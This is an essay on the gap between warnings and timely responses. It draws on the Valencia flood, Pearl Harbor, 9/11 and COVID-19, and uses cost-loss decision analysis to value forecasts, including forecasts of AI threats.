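# The Warning-Response Gap and the Value of AI Threat Forecasting

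## Warnings, responses and the gap between them

The warning-response gap is the shortfall between the action a warning justified and the action people took in time. The term comes from research on preventing wars, but the same pattern occurs in floods, epidemics and surprise attacks. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because much of the work on AI risk is forecasting, and a forecast protects people only if someone acts on it.

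A flood that killed at least 232 people in eastern Spain in October 2024 is a recent example. The national weather service, AEMET, began warning of a storm over Valencia on 25 October. At 7:36 a.m. on 29 October it raised its heavy rain alert to red, the highest level, according to Reuters' *Spain's flood disaster was its worst in recent history* (2024). Valencia University had told its staff the day before not to come to work. The Universitat Politècnica de València stopped classes at 2 p.m. because of the red alert, according to its notice *Level 3 weather alert* (2024). The regional government, whose emergency services were responsible for alerting the public, sent its message to mobile phones at 8:11 p.m. By then water already covered the districts south of the city, as *Assessing the Public Service Role of News Reporting*, an essay on that day's media coverage, records.

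The forecast behind the warning was good, but it badly underestimated the amount of rain. Gascón, Magnusson and colleagues, in *Extreme precipitation in Spain's Valencia region*, found a strong signal of exceptional rain six days ahead and a near-certain one four days ahead, but their models predicted peaks of 150 to 250 mm in a day where gauges measured 500 to 800 mm. River readings also seemed to fall for part of the afternoon, and the region's president, Carlos Mazón, later blamed them for some of the delay. In October 2026, however, an investigating judge saw "clear indications" that two regional emergency officials could have prevented deaths in one district, La Torre, according to RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026). The errors she identified included the officials' ignorance of their own powers. Her finding is part of an investigation and is not a verdict, but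 it places the main fault in the emergency response rather than the forecasting.

### From forecast to defensive action

A forecast is a statement of how likely a threat is, how soon it may come or how bad it may be. A warning is a forecast or plain observation that someone delivers to a person who could act on it, in order to prompt action. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a study of the warning literature and practitioners' views for the US National Intelligence University, similarly treats warning as an explicit communication meant to persuade and to bring about a decision. On that view, a correct paragraph deep in a routine report is not a warning. Defensive action is any step that reduces the likelihood or severity of the harm. In Valencia, the rainfall model produced a forecast, AEMET's red alert was a warning, and closing a campus was defensive action.

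"Justified" is the awkward word in the definition of the gap. A response is justified if the warning gave good reason for it at the time, given how likely the threat was and the downsides of acting. People tend to judge a warning by what happened next, which is a poor test. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who said that people may be "right for the wrong reasons and wrong for the right ...".

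The chain from a threat to an effective response has seven links. People must detect the signs, forecast what they imply, and communicate the result to someone with the power to respond. That person must believe it, decide what to do, have the money, staff and authority to do it, and act before the harm arrives. Military writers use shorter chains. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* sets out Thomas Mahnken's, which has four parts and starts with an enemy action that intelligence services either observe or miss. The longer chain is more useful here because it separates the steps that come after the message arrives, which were the ones that failed in Valencia.

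They also interact. Ikani adopts the view of James Wirtz, a scholar of strategic surprise, that warnings reach a point of diminishing returns because defences take time to mobilise. Just after noon on 29 October, the river authority emailed the region to report a flow of 264 cubic metres per second in the Poyo ravine, the centre of the flooding. Experts told Reuters that rising water there takes less than nine hours to reach the towns. At 18:55 the flow was 2,282 cubic metres per second, and the flood then destroyed the sensor. By 19:00 many towns had lost power, which made it harder to get alerts to phones. The delay therefore left people less time to escape and made it harder to warn them in the time that remained.

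A single warning usually starts several chains of events, one for each recipient. The polytechnic and the regional government had the same red alert, but only the polytechnic responded in time. That makes it hard to argue that the warning was too vague to use.

The idea of the gap comes from diplomacy. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, George and Holl (1997) started from the accepted view among specialists that prevention has little chance without early warning of slowly developing crises. They observed that a warning is a reason to act soon, but policymakers prefer to put off hard choices. If they were right, more notice does not by itself produce more action. An early warning tends to arrive when a crisis is easiest to remedy, but also when the evidence is weakest and waiting is easiest to defend. The complaint persists in NYU Center on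 International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response*, which describes early warning systems for conflict that rarely prompt timely political action, even where the systems themselves are robust.

### Strategic and tactical warning

Warnings differ in how much detail they give. Strategic warning is notice that a kind of threat is growing, without a time, place or method. Tactical warning is notice of a specific, near-term event, with some indication of when, where or how.

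Valencia had both strategic and tactical warning of its flood. Environment ministry reports had identified 24 towns in the region as at high risk of flooding, and people died in 14 of them. Félix Francés, an engineer, had helped to design flood works for the Poyo ravine 17 years earlier, which would have cost $162 million at the time. The plan lapsed in 2017 because nobody had started building. A week after the flood, the national government set aside $11.3 billion for its victims. The failure to use the strategic warning unfolded over a decade, while the failure to use the tactical warning took about twelve hours.

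Researchers disagree about which of the two is worth more. Erik Dahl compared failed and successful cases for his book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). According to a summary by START, a consortium of terrorism researchers, he concluded that prevention depends less on more imagination and better analysis than on precise tactical intelligence combined with decision-makers willing to listen and act. Davis considered what analysis can contribute if surprise is inevitable in *Strategic Warning*, a paper from the CIA's Sherman Kent Center written after the attacks of September 2001.

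A case about a company sale helps reconcile them. Proctor (2025), in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, reviewed a book of 16 case studies edited by Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School, and found that none of them contradicted Dahl. In one, however, strategic warning was essential. Intelligence services had warned in general terms that hostile states could acquire sensitive technology by buying firms, and lawmakers created a legal framework to deal with that threat. When a Russia-connected buyer tried to acquire Bergen AS, the authorities used the framework to act on the tactical warning. Strategic warning, then, is mostly useful for building the means to respond, and tactical warning for deciding when to use them, so a government that waits for tactical warning before it prepares may be unable to act.

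Writers use the two terms in contradictory ways, and Proctor would phase them out in favour of a core vocabulary that defines warning as a mission, a communication and a mindset. Proctor distinguishes four functions within the mission, from exploring the full range of threats to explicitly warning someone with authority. The criticism of the old terms is fair when a threat becomes clear gradually and no obvious line separates one kind of warning from the other. But the terms still make a practical distinction between warnings that give the recipient enough detail to do something specific this week and warnings that don't.

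### Two ways of sorting failures

Grønning and Stenslie divide warning failures into two types. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service either does not detect a threat or does not pass on a warning. In a Type B failure, policymakers receive the warning but do not act on it. The division is easy to apply, and it makes services and policymakers jointly responsible, so a service that did its job is not blamed when a minister ignores its warning. But it does not settle who is at fault when a warning fails to persuade. Henry Kissinger reportedly told an intelligence official, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." Whether the warning was weak or Kissinger was stubborn depends on how far persuasion is part of the warner's job, and Proctor takes the editors to mean that there are limits to it.

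Ikani objects to sorting outcomes into plain success and failure. She instead grades a warning process separately on three dimensions, each on a five-grade scale from full success to complete failure. The analytical dimension covers how accurately and how early analysts understood the threat. The process dimension covers whether the warning reached the right people in usable form. The political dimension covers receptivity, or how ready decision-makers were to hear, believe and use the warning. Ikani tried the scale on three cases, using 23 public records.

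| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| EU warning before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

The American case is the best argument for the scale. Dutch intelligence had penetrated a Russian hacking group in 2014, and in 2015 it told the US National Security Agency that the group was inside the Democratic National Committee's network. The FBI had the information by summer. In September an agent called the committee's switchboard and was transferred to a general help desk. An employee who later spoke to the agent wrote a mild memo, partly out of doubt that the caller worked for the FBI. The committee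 began to cooperate fully in June 2016, and in July WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails.

Under the two-way scheme this probably counts as Type A, since no effective warning got through. But that label would lead reformers to improve detection, which had worked about as well as it ever does, when the failure was in a telephone call. Ikani criticizes blanket labels for leading to this kind of misdirected repair.

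One weakness of the scale is that its grades are one scholar's reading of documents, made with hindsight, and another reader could move several of them by a step. A more serious weakness is that it does not measure whether decision-makers act effectively. Full success requires only that they receive the warning in time, accept it, understand it and consider what to do, so a warning can score full marks on all three dimensions and still leave a wide warning-response gap. Ikani counts the American warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a success, since the Biden administration accepted it in full. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, an essay by someone who worked on the run-up to the invasion, agrees that the warning succeeded but treats the episode as a prime example of failure, because the policy response did not match the warning's clarity or urgency.

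### What AI threat forecasting consists of

Forecasts of AI threats come from at least five kinds of work. Capability tests give a model tasks that matter for some threat, such as breaking into a simulated network, and measure how far it gets. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future, such as the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, which the evaluation organisation METR tracks. Expert elicitation asks specialists or practised forecasters for probabilities and dates, through surveys, tournaments or prediction markets. Threat intelligence reports what attackers are already doing with AI. Scenarios describe a plausible course of events in enough detail to plan for it, often without giving it a probability.

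In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed most of these methods for the research organisation RAND. They studied forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive rather than forecasts of particular threats, but the same problems apply to both. Leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years of release. Survey answers vary widely with the wording of the question. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. However, surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. The median on the forecasting platform Metaculus went from about 2070 to about 2033 in roughly six years.

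Most of this output is strategic warning. It indicates that a kind of harm is becoming possible, perhaps by a certain year, but seldom identifies who will attempt it or against whom. Threat intelligence comes closest to tactical warning, but it depends on attacks or preparations that have already begun.

Sarma and colleagues note that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, in part because a forecast rarely shows how a decision would change the outcome. An official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening learns little about whether any available measure would lower that chance to 10 percent.

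If the five links after the forecast each held nine times in ten, independently of one another, a correct forecast would lead to timely action 59 percent of the time. If each held seven times in ten, the figure would be 17 percent. Real links are not independent. As Ikani points out, a clear and timely warning is easier to pass on, and clarity can affect whether politicians listen. This is the best reason to keep improving forecasts even where institutions respond badly.

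It is hard to know how far that effect reaches. After the Valencia flood, Gascón and colleagues, whose forecasts had missed two thirds of the peak rainfall, sensibly called for higher-resolution models. But AEMET's alert was already at its highest level more than twelve hours before the region sent its message. A more accurate rainfall forecast might have frightened officials into sending it sooner, or they might not have acted on it any sooner than on the information they already had. The value of better forecasts is similarly uncertain for AI if the steps that follow a forecast are weak.

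## What Pearl Harbor, 9/11 and COVID-19 show about missed warnings

Better forecasts could help a great deal if governments usually fail because nobody gave them a good warning, but will do little if governments usually ignore the good warnings they get. Scholars of intelligence have argued since the 1960s about which failure is more common, mostly with surprise attacks in mind.

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts attributed major intelligence failures mainly to leaders' psychology rather than to analysts missing relevant data. He argued that people in authority often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, and that a lack of warning had not been the main problem in major surprise attacks. He doubted that reorganising intelligence agencies would solve this, because the evidence would still be ambiguous and leaders short of time.

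Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, reads much of the same history differently from Betts. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, he argues that the necessary intelligence was often missing, and he rejects the common view that attacks succeed because good warnings get lost or officials fail to "connect the dots". He therefore puts precise warning ahead of better analysis, and he finds that general warnings seldom lead anyone to act. Betts and Dahl both care about how receptive leaders are to warnings, but they disagree about how often leaders had warnings specific enough to act on.

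### Pearl Harbor

Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on the morning of 7 December 1941 and killed about 2,400 Americans. US commanders had already considered this kind of attack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an air attack on Pearl Harbor had been a standard scenario in the fleet's annual exercises since 1928. In December 1940 Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, the senior officer for the Navy's shore forces in Hawaii, told Navy leaders that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike there. In August 1941 the *Honolulu Advertiser* ran the headline "General Short Sees Danger of Oahu Air Raid", referring to Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii.

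The warnings became more urgent as war approached, but they were about places other than Pearl Harbor. On 27 November the Navy sent its commanders a war warning that listed the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as likely targets. Japan did attack the first two on the opening day of the war and Borneo a week later. The Navy also acted on its expectations, using carriers to reinforce Wake and Midway in early December. Its analysts in Hawaii expected an assault on Malaya.

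The response in Hawaii was poor. According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, the Navy did not share the war warning with the Army's intelligence staff, although Short himself knew of it. Short thought the main danger was sabotage, so his crews parked their aircraft close together where guards could watch them. This made the aircraft easy targets from the air. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, Army radar operators saw a group of aircraft approaching Oahu. The lieutenant on duty took them for American B-17 bombers arriving from the mainland and, without radioing the aircraft to check, told the operators to disregard them.

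Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) gives the classic explanation. It separates signals (evidence of the coming danger) from noise (irrelevant or misleading material). Wohlstetter concluded that the United States had plenty of signals: "Never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy." But in Washington those signals competed for attention with a large volume of reports from Europe. Alerts in June, July and October 1941 had passed without an attack. Only a handful of people saw the decoded Japanese messages known as MAGIC, and only briefly, and each assumed that the others would interpret them the same way.

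In the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, L. B. Kirkpatrick quotes at length Wohlstetter's qualifications to her argument. No single person or agency ever held all the signals at once. None of the last-minute estimates included Pearl Harbor among the targets, and nobody knew the hour or date of the attack. Without these qualifications, her argument is easily mistaken for a claim that the files already contained the answer.

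Ariel Levite thought these gaps were the main reason for the surprise. His book *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway and argued that good warning of the Hawaii attack had been missing. This challenges the theory of signals and noise, which assumes that the decisive signals were available. If they were not, no admiral could have found them by thinking more clearly or paying closer attention.

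Work on Japanese radio deception supports Levite. Hanyok found in *Catching the Fox Unaware* that the Japanese navy gathered the strike force, trained it and sent it to its launch point without American intelligence discovering it, largely because of a plan in which the fleet kept radio silence while stations on land transmitted false messages. Edward Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, noticed the lack of traffic from the carriers but took it to mean they were still in home waters. American codebreakers could not yet read enough of the Japanese navy's main code to correct him. According to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Dahl reached much the same conclusion as Levite but also held commanders partly responsible.

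Levite and Dahl make the better case that no one had tactical warning before that morning. In Grønning and Stenslie's scheme, Pearl Harbor was mostly a Type A failure. But the commanders had enough general warning to adopt a rule that someone must identify unknown aircraft on radar. The rule would have taken very little effort and been useful whatever day the Japanese attacked.

### Midway, six months later

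The same fleet received a much better warning in May 1942. After months of work, Joseph Rochefort's team of naval codebreakers in Hawaii had learned to read part of the Japanese naval code JN-25. They concluded that Japan was planning a major attack on the American base at Midway, as the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* describes.

American forces detected the Japanese carriers only nine days after Layton gave his forecast to Admiral Chester Nimitz, the fleet's new commander, according to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway Five Intelligence Takeaways for Today* (2025). Nimitz recalled one carrier force from the South Pacific, and it sailed for Midway on 28 May. Repair crews finished emergency work on the damaged carrier *Yorktown* on 30 May. *Yorktown* joined the other force at sea on 2 June, and American aircraft went on to sink four Japanese carriers.

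Nimitz had to choose between rival estimates from two teams of naval intelligence officers. *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford, 2020) records the argument for being ready by 3 June. If the Japanese did not come, the Navy might "look silly", but its ships would have time to refuel and return. If they came and the fleet was not ready, it would be Pearl Harbor again. Nimitz accepted the risk of a false alarm because it would do less harm than being caught unprepared.

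Midway is good evidence for Dahl's view, because information was the main thing that had improved since December. But Nimitz also had carriers within reach and a dockyard that could repair one quickly, and his fleet had just suffered a surprise attack. A peacetime admiral with the same intercepts might have waited for the two teams to agree.

### The attacks of 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, 19 members of the terrorist group al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. The US government already knew about the group and was responding, though slowly. An essay in Small Wars Journal therefore classes 9/11, like Pearl Harbor, as a tactical surprise, in which officials knew the enemy but missed the operation.

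*Warnings Unheeded, Again* (Dahl, 2020) lists many of the general warnings that came before 9/11. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, had warned about al-Qaeda, and several commissions had warned of terrorist attacks inside the United States. Agencies and think tanks had run exercises in which terrorists used aircraft as bombs. Even the Federal Aviation Administration's small intelligence office had reported a growing threat.

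Threat reports multiplied in the spring and summer of 2001. On 6 August President George W. Bush received a CIA briefing titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". Critics usually cite this document as evidence that he had been warned. Much of it covered past events, but it also included reports that the FBI had seen suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings and had about 70 related investigations under way. It did not include a date, the hijackers' names or a plan to fly aircraft into buildings. Dahl points out that none of that summer's warnings referred to the actual plot.

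A president could still have acted on such a briefing, for example by asking the FBI what its 70 investigations had found. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the government, found no sign that Bush and his top advisers again discussed a possible al-Qaeda attack inside the country before it happened. Ikani attributes some of the poor reception to the administration's focus on missile defence, the centrepiece of its security policy.

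More specific information existed at lower levels of government. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, had a US visa. The agency did not ask for his name to go on a watchlist until late August 2001, when he was already in the country. This case doesn't fit Betts's account well, because leaders cannot dismiss information they never received. It doesn't fit Dahl's perfectly either, because the CIA had a precise, usable fact and did not turn it into a warning for about 19 months.

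The 9/11 Commission blamed much of the failure on a lack of imagination. Most officials had not grasped how dangerous al-Qaeda was, so they were unwilling to take the steps that might have stopped it. Amy Zegart, a political scientist, called organisational deficiencies "the root cause". Dahl used evidence from failed plots to argue in the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008) that both diagnoses were wrong, or at least that acting on them would not prevent the next attack.

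In 1993 the FBI stopped a plot to bomb the United Nations headquarters, two road tunnels and other New York landmarks. Agents arrested the plotters while they were mixing fuel and fertiliser in steel drums. Only a few months earlier, the same agencies had failed to prevent a bombing at the World Trade Center. This time they had an informant inside the group, and the earlier bombing had made senior officials more willing to listen. Nobody had reorganised the agencies or trained them to be more imaginative in between.

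This is a strong argument against expecting much from reorganisation, but a weaker one for thinking that organisation doesn't matter, because agencies can succeed in one case despite a defect that makes them fail in another. An informant's report on al-Mihdhar would not have helped if it had stopped at the same desk. But Dahl is right that no inquiry can show that more imagination would have led anyone to the hijackers.

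### COVID-19

The pandemic that began in China in late 2019 followed years of warnings. In January 2019 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the world remained vulnerable to a large outbreak of contagious disease. That October the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners ran an exercise simulating the global spread of a new coronavirus. In November a commission at the think tank CSIS published a report urging the United States to strengthen its health security.

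Coats's warning shows why such statements achieve little. In the same testimony, he also warned of cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, competition between great powers and environmental change. In Just Security's *Lessons from COVID-19*, Dahl asks where policymakers would have started even if they had wanted to act. A list that broad gives them no reason to put one threat ahead of the rest.

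Britain's government rated a major health emergency as a top-tier security threat in 2010 and wrote a pandemic strategy in 2011. Ikani, citing evidence to the public inquiry, writes that the strategy was for influenza "to the exclusion of planning for other viruses with pandemic potential". In a leaked 2018 risk assessment, officials scored the impact of pandemic influenza at five out of five and that of newly identified infectious diseases at three. The new coronavirus spread more through people without symptoms than influenza does, and doctors did not already have antiviral drugs that they could adapt to it.

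Two exercises in 2016 had exposed some of the weaknesses. British officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice and an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. Reports on the exercises described the country's preparedness as "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They also said the government relied too much on its experience of the 2009 swine flu and was losing some of the knowledge it had gained then. By June 2020, months after the virus arrived, the government had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations from Cygnus. One lesson was about sharing information between public bodies, and poor sharing hampered decisions in 2020.

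The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials believed the warnings of a pandemic and the government made a plan, but the plan depended on a guess about which virus would come. The government then left much of the remaining work unfinished. The original warning was broad enough to justify a more flexible plan, with mass testing and contact tracing for a disease that no existing drug could treat.

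When the COVID-19 outbreak began, specific warnings came late and were partly wrong. Chinese officials held back reports in the first weeks. President Donald Trump received his first intelligence briefing on the virus on 23 January 2020, and the briefer told him the "good news" that the disease did not seem very deadly. According to a Senate committee, US public health surveillance missed at least half of the cases entering the country in January and February. In *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure*, Dahl gives late and insufficient warning a large share of the blame, alongside the administration's aversion to scientific advice and a fragmented public health system.

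By early February, though, Washington's main problem was no longer a lack of warning. On 7 February Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus spread through the air and was "more deadly than even your strenuous flus", but he still took no decisive action. Intelligence agencies briefed both congressional intelligence committees that month. In Britain, the inquiry later called February 2020 a "lost month", and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, has admitted that he "should have twigged" sooner how serious the virus was. Meanwhile, some Asian governments tried to contain the virus fully.

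The slow response to COVID-19 is the best evidence for Betts in the three cases. Leaders knew which disease was coming and where it was spreading, and they had weeks to act. Dahl himself thinks that a lack of receptivity did more damage here than before 9/11. He adds that Trump's role cannot explain why so many other countries, and many American states and cities, also moved slowly. The late warning shortened the time available, and the slow response used up most of what was left.

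### Why post-mortems mislead

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who already knew the outcome. Wohlstetter wrote that it is much easier to sort the relevant signals from the irrelevant ones after an event, whereas beforehand a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". Bloch's memo looks prophetic because historians know which memo to look for. The Navy's warning about Borneo was also correct, but it gets little attention because the disaster was in Hawaii.

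James Wirtz has proposed a "first law of intelligence failure": after a surprise attack, investigators always find warnings that were already in the intelligence system. If he is right, finding a warning does very little to explain why a particular attack succeeded. Suppose that analysts issue 100 general warnings in a decade and that two disasters follow, each anticipated by a different warning. An inquiry will correctly find that a warning preceded each disaster, but an official who received all 100 will remember 98 that came to nothing. The inquiry's finding is therefore a poor guide to what the official should have done with any one warning.

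Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. The researcher reputedly said that worriers came to him every year with predictions of war, and that he denied them each time and "was only wrong twice". His forecasts were right in almost every year, but they would have been useless to anyone who needed to prepare for a world war.

The choice of cases also distorts the picture. Scholars mostly study failures, partly because successes are less visible and often remain classified, as Ikani notes. Several of the most widely available databases of terrorist incidents leave out foiled attacks. A researcher who looks only at disasters will find ambiguous evidence, rival agencies and distracted leaders in nearly all of them, and may conclude that these caused the disasters. To show that, the researcher would also have to show that these conditions are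 less common when warnings succeed. The Navy, for example, also had rival intelligence teams before Midway, where its warning succeeded.

Dahl's comparison of successes and failures is therefore an improvement, but his sample has a bias of its own. The foiled plots that become public are mainly those that ended in arrests. In 2007, for example, the FBI arrested six men who planned to attack Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey. A shop clerk had reported a video they brought in for copying, and agents with two informants then watched the group for 15 months. Cases like this make precise intelligence look decisive. If a locked cockpit door deters someone from attempting a hijacking, there is no arrest and no case to study. General warnings may prevent some attacks in this way, and Dahl's method would miss them.

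Receptivity is also hard to measure separately from the result. Nimitz looks receptive and Trump unreceptive because we know that Nimitz acted and Trump did not. Unless researchers can tell which leaders are receptive before they decide, the claim that specific warnings work when leaders are receptive means little more than that warnings work when people act on them.

### Which version of the claim survives

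Two more recent cases suggest that even specific warnings may not be enough. American and British intelligence services warned of Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, and by 19 February they could cite field hospitals near the border. The United States shared its warnings with its allies, but the French and German governments remained unconvinced. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. In Israel, intelligence officials had a report of Hamas's plan for a large cross-border attack about 14 months before the October 2023 attack. The report included a good deal about the method, though not the date, but officials dismissed it as "totally imaginative".

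Dahl is right that precision helps, but people can still dismiss precise warnings, as Betts argues. General warnings occasionally produce action on their own, as when Norwegian lawmakers gave the authorities power over foreign purchases of sensitive firms. But in the three main cases, general warnings led to exercises, reports and a pandemic plan designed for a different virus.

COVID-19, from about February 2020, fits the strong version of the claim, which is that leaders had adequate warning of the event and chose to ignore it. 9/11 fits only in part, because the most useful facts never reached top leaders. Pearl Harbor does not fit, because nobody with the power to act knew the target or the date.

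A weaker claim holds up better: in all three cases, governments had enough warning to prepare, though not enough to stop the event before it started. They could have checked unknown aircraft, put a known al-Qaeda associate on a watchlist or built up testing for an unfamiliar virus without knowing when they would need these measures. Wohlstetter reached a similar conclusion by the end of her study, writing that our plans "must work without" certainty.

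Even this version needs caution, because hindsight also makes some preparations seem more obvious than they were. The officials who neglected pandemics had dozens of other threats to prepare for and could not have paid for everything. The criticism is fairest where a measure was cheap or would have helped against several threats. The watchlist and the radar check easily meet that standard, while a large reserve of testing capacity is more debatable.

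Most forecasts about AI are still general. This record suggests that better forecasts will help most if they become specific enough to guide a particular response, or if someone uses the general ones to prepare early. The record is less encouraging about whether people will listen before a disaster, since in both successes they were already willing to listen because of an earlier one. Nimitz believed his codebreakers six months after Pearl Harbor, and New York's police and FBI took the 1993 plot seriously a few months after the World Trade Center bombing.

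## What a warning is worth when it may not be acted on

If people often ignore warnings until after a disaster, forecasts are worth less than their accuracy suggests. Decision analysis, which Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard helped to develop in the 1960s, gives a way to calculate how much less. It starts from the value of information, which is the average result of the best choices available with the information minus the average result of the best choice available without it. This difference is the most anyone should pay for the information.

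The economist Hirshleifer (1971) wrote in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, "Information is of value only if it can affect action." An accurate forecast can therefore be worth nothing if it would not change any decision.

### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists have long used a simple version of this method called the cost-loss model, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to the early twentieth century. In the model, someone faces a possible harm and must decide whether to pay for protection.

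Suppose a hospital network has a 10 percent chance of a serious cyberattack next month. An attack would cost it $1 million, or $200,000 if its defences are up. Putting the defences up means hiring extra staff and taking some systems offline, which costs $100,000 whether or not an attack comes. Defending therefore costs $100,000 plus a 10 percent chance of losing $200,000, or $120,000 on average. Doing nothing costs $100,000 on average. Without further information, the network should do nothing, though the margin is small.

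The action threshold is the probability of harm above which defensive action is worth its cost. Defence costs the network 100 and saves it 800 if an attack comes, so the probability of an attack times 800 must be more than 100. The threshold is therefore 12.5 percent. In general, it is the cost of the defence divided by the loss the defence avoids.

Thresholds in real life are often low. Richardson lists estimates of 3 percent for protecting drying raisins, 2 to 5 percent for orchards and 12.5 percent for gritting roads. When protection costs this little compared with the damage, it is worth acting long before the harm becomes more likely than not.

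Suppose the network now receives a forecast with a hit rate of 80 percent, meaning that a warning comes before 80 percent of attacks, and a false positive rate of 10 percent, meaning that a warning also comes in 10 percent of the months without an attack. Over 1,000 such months there would be 100 attacks, 80 of them with a warning, and 90 warnings with no attack. Of the 170 warnings, 80 would be right, so the chance of an attack after a warning is 47 percent, well above the threshold. In months without a warning the chance is 2.4 percent, so the network can safely do nothing.

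The network gains 700 each time it defends against a real attack (the 800 it avoids losing minus the 100 it spends). This happens in 8 percent of months, so the average gain is 56 a month. The network also wastes 100 in the 9 percent of months with a false alarm, an average loss of 9 a month. The forecast is therefore worth 47 a month. A perfect forecast would be worth 70, since the network would gain 700 in the 10 percent of months with an attack and waste nothing.

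More than half of the forecast's warnings are false alarms, yet it has two thirds of the value of a perfect forecast. A manager who judged it by its false alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by the event, might well cancel it.

### What changes when people may not respond

The analysis so far assumes that the network acts on every warning. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, dropped that assumption. They distinguished prescriptive models, which describe how people should respond to a forecast, from descriptive models, which describe how they actually respond. To make the cost-loss model more descriptive, they added a compliance rate, q, the probability that someone acts after a warning.

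The response probability, q, is the chance that a warning which justifies action leads to that action in time. If managers ignore a warning, the network does what it would have done without the forecast and gains nothing. The forecast's realized value, which accounts for the response probability, is therefore q times 47, or 14.1 when q is 0.3.

The 0.3 is only an illustration, but an organisation doesn't have to be dysfunctional to score that low. If each of the four steps after a warning arrives, from believing it to acting in time, succeeds 74 percent of the time independently of the others, the chance that all four succeed is about 0.3.

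At a response probability (q) of 0.3, even a perfect forecast has a realized value of only 21, less than half of what the imperfect forecast is worth to a network that always responds. Raising q to 0.45 would add slightly more value than making the forecast perfect, although this comparison doesn't account for what each improvement would cost.

A low probability that people will act on a warning (q) does not by itself justify changing when to warn. Roulston and Smith show that if the forecaster's choices don't affect q, the best probability threshold for warning is still the ordinary action threshold, because an ignored warning adds no expense in the model. The best threshold changes if false alarms make people less likely to respond later.

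### When the response depends on the forecast

Multiplying by q also assumes that managers' chance of ignoring a warning doesn't depend on whether the warning is correct or how good the forecasting system is. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true.

The value of the warnings depends partly on the managers' judgement. If other evidence let them act only on the correct warnings, they would respond to 47 percent of all warnings and gain 56 a month, which is more than they would gain by obeying every warning. If they somehow acted only on the false alarms, they would respond to 53 percent and lose 9 a month. A researcher who counted only how often managers acted would find the two networks almost equally responsive, so estimating realized value also requires knowing which warnings people act on.

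The quality of a forecast can also change q. Suppose the network buys a sharper forecast, with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent, which would be worth 58.5 if managers always responded. At a q of 0.3, its realized value is 17.6, only 3.5 more than before. But if managers trust it more and q rises to 0.5, the realized value is 29.3, and most of the improvement comes from the added trust. This calculation illustrates Ikani's point about clear and timely warnings.

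The dependence can run the other way. An accurate warning of something very expensive to prevent may be harder to accept than a vague warning of something cheap to prevent, and q would then be lowest for the warnings that matter most. Roulston and Smith called the relationship between warnings and compliance "poorly understood". They also pointed out that people's responses affect one another, since someone deciding whether to evacuate may look at what the neighbours are doing.

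Richardson notes that the model also puts all consequences into numbers and assumes that the user cares only about average long-run expense. It assumes a single defence that is either fully on or fully off, and an attacker who doesn't change plans in response. It also needs a known hit rate and false positive rate. Weather services can estimate theirs from thousands of past forecasts, but nobody has a record like that for a new kind of AI-enabled attack. For such threats, the model is more useful for finding which facts would change a decision than for calculating a warning's precise value.

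### When defence is expensive

Suppose the only effective defence is to shut down most of the network's systems and cancel operations, which costs 500. The action threshold rises to 500 divided by 800, or 62.5 percent. After a warning from the first forecast, the chance of an attack is still only 47 percent, so the network should not act. The forecast is now worth nothing, although it is as accurate as before. If the network acted on the warnings anyway, it would lose 21 a month, because the false alarms would cost more than the avoided attacks would save.

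The sharper forecast crosses the threshold, since the chance of an attack after one of its warnings is 67 percent. It is worth 4.5 a month, or 1.35 if q is 0.3. The table gives the value of each forecast at several defence costs, assuming the network responds in the best way.

| Cost of defence | Action threshold | Best choice without a forecast | First forecast (80% hits, 10% false positives) | Sharper forecast (90% hits, 5% false positives) | Perfect forecast |
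|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25% | Always defend | 0 | 0.65 | 9 |
| 100 | 12.5% | Never defend | 47 | 58.5 | 70 |
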